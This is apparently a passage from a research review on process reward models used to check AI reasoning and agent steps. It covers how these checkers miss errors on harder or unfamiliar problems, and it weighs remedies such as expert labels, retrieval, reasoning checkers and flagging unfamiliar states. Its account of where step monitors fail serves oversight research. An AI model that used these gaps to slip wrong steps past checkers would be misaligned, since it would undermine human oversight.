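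For oversight, accepting a wrong step is worse than rejecting an unfamiliar one. A checker that rejected every step it didn't recognise would create extra work for people, but it would also show them where to look, while a wrong step that is accepted gives them no such sign. The result weakens premise 3 for checkers that have to judge single steps, even if they can still help to choose among answers.

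Recent checkers trained on automatic labels show a similar drop. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports F1 scores of 35.2 on GSM8K, 38.8 on MATH, 17.9 on OlympiadBench and 18.9 on Omni-MATH for a checker trained with a common labelling method. This method labels a step as good if a model that continues from it several times often reaches the right answer. The paper's own method scores higher on average.

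Automatic step labels based on final answers get worse on harder problems, because models more often reach right answers through wrong steps. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. Developers who label steps this way on hard problems therefore risk marking as correct the errors that the checker most needs to learn to catch.

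*Hard2Verify* (2025) is closer to current use because it contains frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, many of them open-ended. It counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. ProcessBench asks only for the first error, which avoids having to decide whether valid algebra applied to a wrong number counts as an error. Under Hard2Verify's stricter rule, a checker has to trace where each value came from, so it depends more on distant context.

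Even a general model used as a judge can approve every step of a solution that reaches a wrong answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model judged each step of solutions to the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. For one of the trained solvers, the judge approved every step of four solutions with wrong final answers. Unless those solutions were incomplete, the judge must have missed at least one error in each.

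### Checking the steps of agents

There is less evidence about agents. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a process reward model for a programming task, because most existing ones learned from mathematics or general reasoning. The solver reads a faulty program and works step by step towards a test that exposes the bug. On steps with human-verified labels, the reward model was right 77.1 percent of the time. Of the steps it approved, 80.8 percent were good, and it approved 78.6 percent of all good steps.

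These figures imply that about 57 percent of the steps were good and that the checker approved about a quarter of the bad ones. On harder tasks the solver would make more mistakes, so the checker's approvals would become less reliable even if it met no unfamiliar states and judged good and bad steps as accurately as before. For example, if only 30 percent of the steps were good and the checker still approved 78.6 percent of those and a quarter of the rest, only about 57 percent of the approved steps would be good. The paper gives no results by difficulty, so it can't show whether the checker itself would also get worse.

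Premise 2 is also harder to satisfy for agents. Whether deleting a file is safe can depend on a command from 50 turns earlier or on something that no command has displayed. A checker that reads only the history may then be unable to judge the step, however familiar it looks, and more labels on easy steps would not supply the missing information.

### Labelling steps from hard problems

The most direct remedy is to have people label the steps that easy problems lack, but this works only if people can judge those steps. Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and asked them only to find errors, not to solve the problems. The experts still hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more checked it if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30 percent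 of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed.

The experts disagreed more on harder problems. The first three agreed on 66.7 percent of the flawed GSM8K solutions that the team kept, but on only 47.8 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for easy steps, but less well for the harder steps needed to fill the gaps in premise 2. Experts checking work on an open research question would also lack the reference solutions that come with olympiad problems.

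Human labels do seem to be worth their cost. On Omni-MATH, the checker trained on PRM800K scored 44.3, while three checkers trained on automatic labels scored between 15.8 and 23.8. The checkers also started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, so the advantage comes from better labels and a better starting model, not from labels on olympiad steps. A fair test of the remedy would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of labels, one using easy problems and the other hard problems, and compare them on new hard problems. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture of levels would be safer than either set alone, though they studied solvers rather than checkers.

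Labelling every hard step is impractical for long tasks. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that human evaluation gets more expensive as chains of reasoning grow longer and agents take more steps. People may also need a model's help to find the errors. The remaining remedies are to get more from existing labels or to choose more carefully what people review.

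### Retrieving similar steps

Zhu and colleagues give the checker labelled examples that resemble the step it has to judge. Their method looks up similar questions, then searches the solutions to those questions for similar steps. The checker receives both, with their labels, before it decides. If a new step is a variation on a known one, the examples can make the state more familiar to the checker without further training.

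The team trained four versions of the checker on PRM800K, with and without each kind of example. The table shows their F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Examples retrieved | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |

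Retrieval helped on every set, and most on GSM8K, the easiest. Unfamiliarity could still explain this, because the checker had trained only on MATH problems but could also retrieve labelled solutions to GSM8K problems. On Omni-MATH, retrieving similar steps helped more than retrieving similar questions, as one would expect if new kinds of problems sometimes contain steps that resemble known ones.

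Using both kinds of example narrowed the gap between MATH and Omni-MATH from 16.6 to 13.8 points, so most of the decline with difficulty remained. Retrieval can't help with a step that resembles nothing in the collection, which contains only GSM8K and MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues warn that their similarity measure compares general wording and meaning, and that problems can sound alike but need different mathematics.

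### Checkers that reason at length

A checker can also write out its reasoning before it decides, which turns one unfamiliar judgment into several smaller steps. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview rejected the false rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) by testing it at 30°. Of the models Zheng and colleagues tested on ProcessBench, the two built to reason at length, QwQ and o1-mini, scored highest on every set, but they also differ from the other checkers in size and training.

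Liu and colleagues collect fairer comparisons, in which both checkers start from the same model but one gives only a score and the other writes out its reasoning. The checkers first chose among 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K, a kind of problem they had trained on. Final accuracy was 91.0 percent with the score-only checker and 93.4 percent with the reasoning checker. On MATH, which was new to them, they chose among 32 solutions to each problem, and the reasoning checker raised accuracy from 39.0 to 44.6 percent. The gain in points was larger on the harder, unfamiliar MATH problems, but it removed a smaller share of the remaining failures, 9 percent compared with 27 percent on GSM8K.

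Longer reasoning may also help a solver much more than a checker. Liu and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.5 to 76.7 percent. Its accuracy at judging whole solutions rose only from 87.3 to 90.7 percent on MATH problems and from 64.1 to 67.0 percent on OlympiadBench, and it fell slightly on a third set of mathematics problems. If this holds more widely, extended reasoning could increase the difficulty of checking solutions faster than it improves the checker. Across models, though, better solvers were usually better judges too.

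A checker that reasons produces its own chain, which can reach unfamiliar states or contain mistakes. A formal proof checker avoids this problem, but only for tasks that people can state formally.

### Flagging unfamiliar states

If a system could recognise unfamiliar states, it could send only those to people. For example, if it flagged 5 percent of an agent's 80 steps, a person would have to read 4 steps closely instead of 80. This would relax premise 2, because hard tasks could contain some new steps as long as someone noticed them and could judge them.

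High variance in a reward model's scores may signal that an input is unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lou and colleagues gave a reward model random multiplications with large numbers, which its training data were unlikely to contain. The scores varied far more than on familiar data. This experiment is close to the toy arithmetic example, but multiplication of any size may also have been rare in the training data, so the larger variance can't be attributed to the size of the numbers alone.

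A checker's stated confidence is less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) examines a judge that estimates the chance that an answer is right. On hard problems, the judge still scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89 percent of the time. But on average it gave answers a 28 percent chance of being right, when only 17 percent were. The paper attributes this overestimate to the adjustment that turns the judge's raw scores into probabilities, which was based on answers to problems of mixed difficulty and didn't suit a set with so few right answers.

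In this case the shift affected the judge's ranking of answers less than its probabilities. Having people review the lowest-scoring tenth of answers would therefore be safer than having them review every answer below a fixed probability, and a few labels from hard problems might be enough to correct the probabilities. But this judge rated whole answers. The ProcessBench results suggest that a step checker can also accept wrong steps, and if it gives them high scores, people who review only low-scoring steps would miss them.

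A flag must also ignore harmless novelty, such as a new name, or people would have to review far too much text. Researchers could test a flag by having experts label the steps it selects and an equal number of randomly chosen steps, all from hard problems. If the flag works, the checker should be wrong more often on the selected steps, including steps it had confidently approved. Disagreements among the experts would show how many of those steps people can judge.
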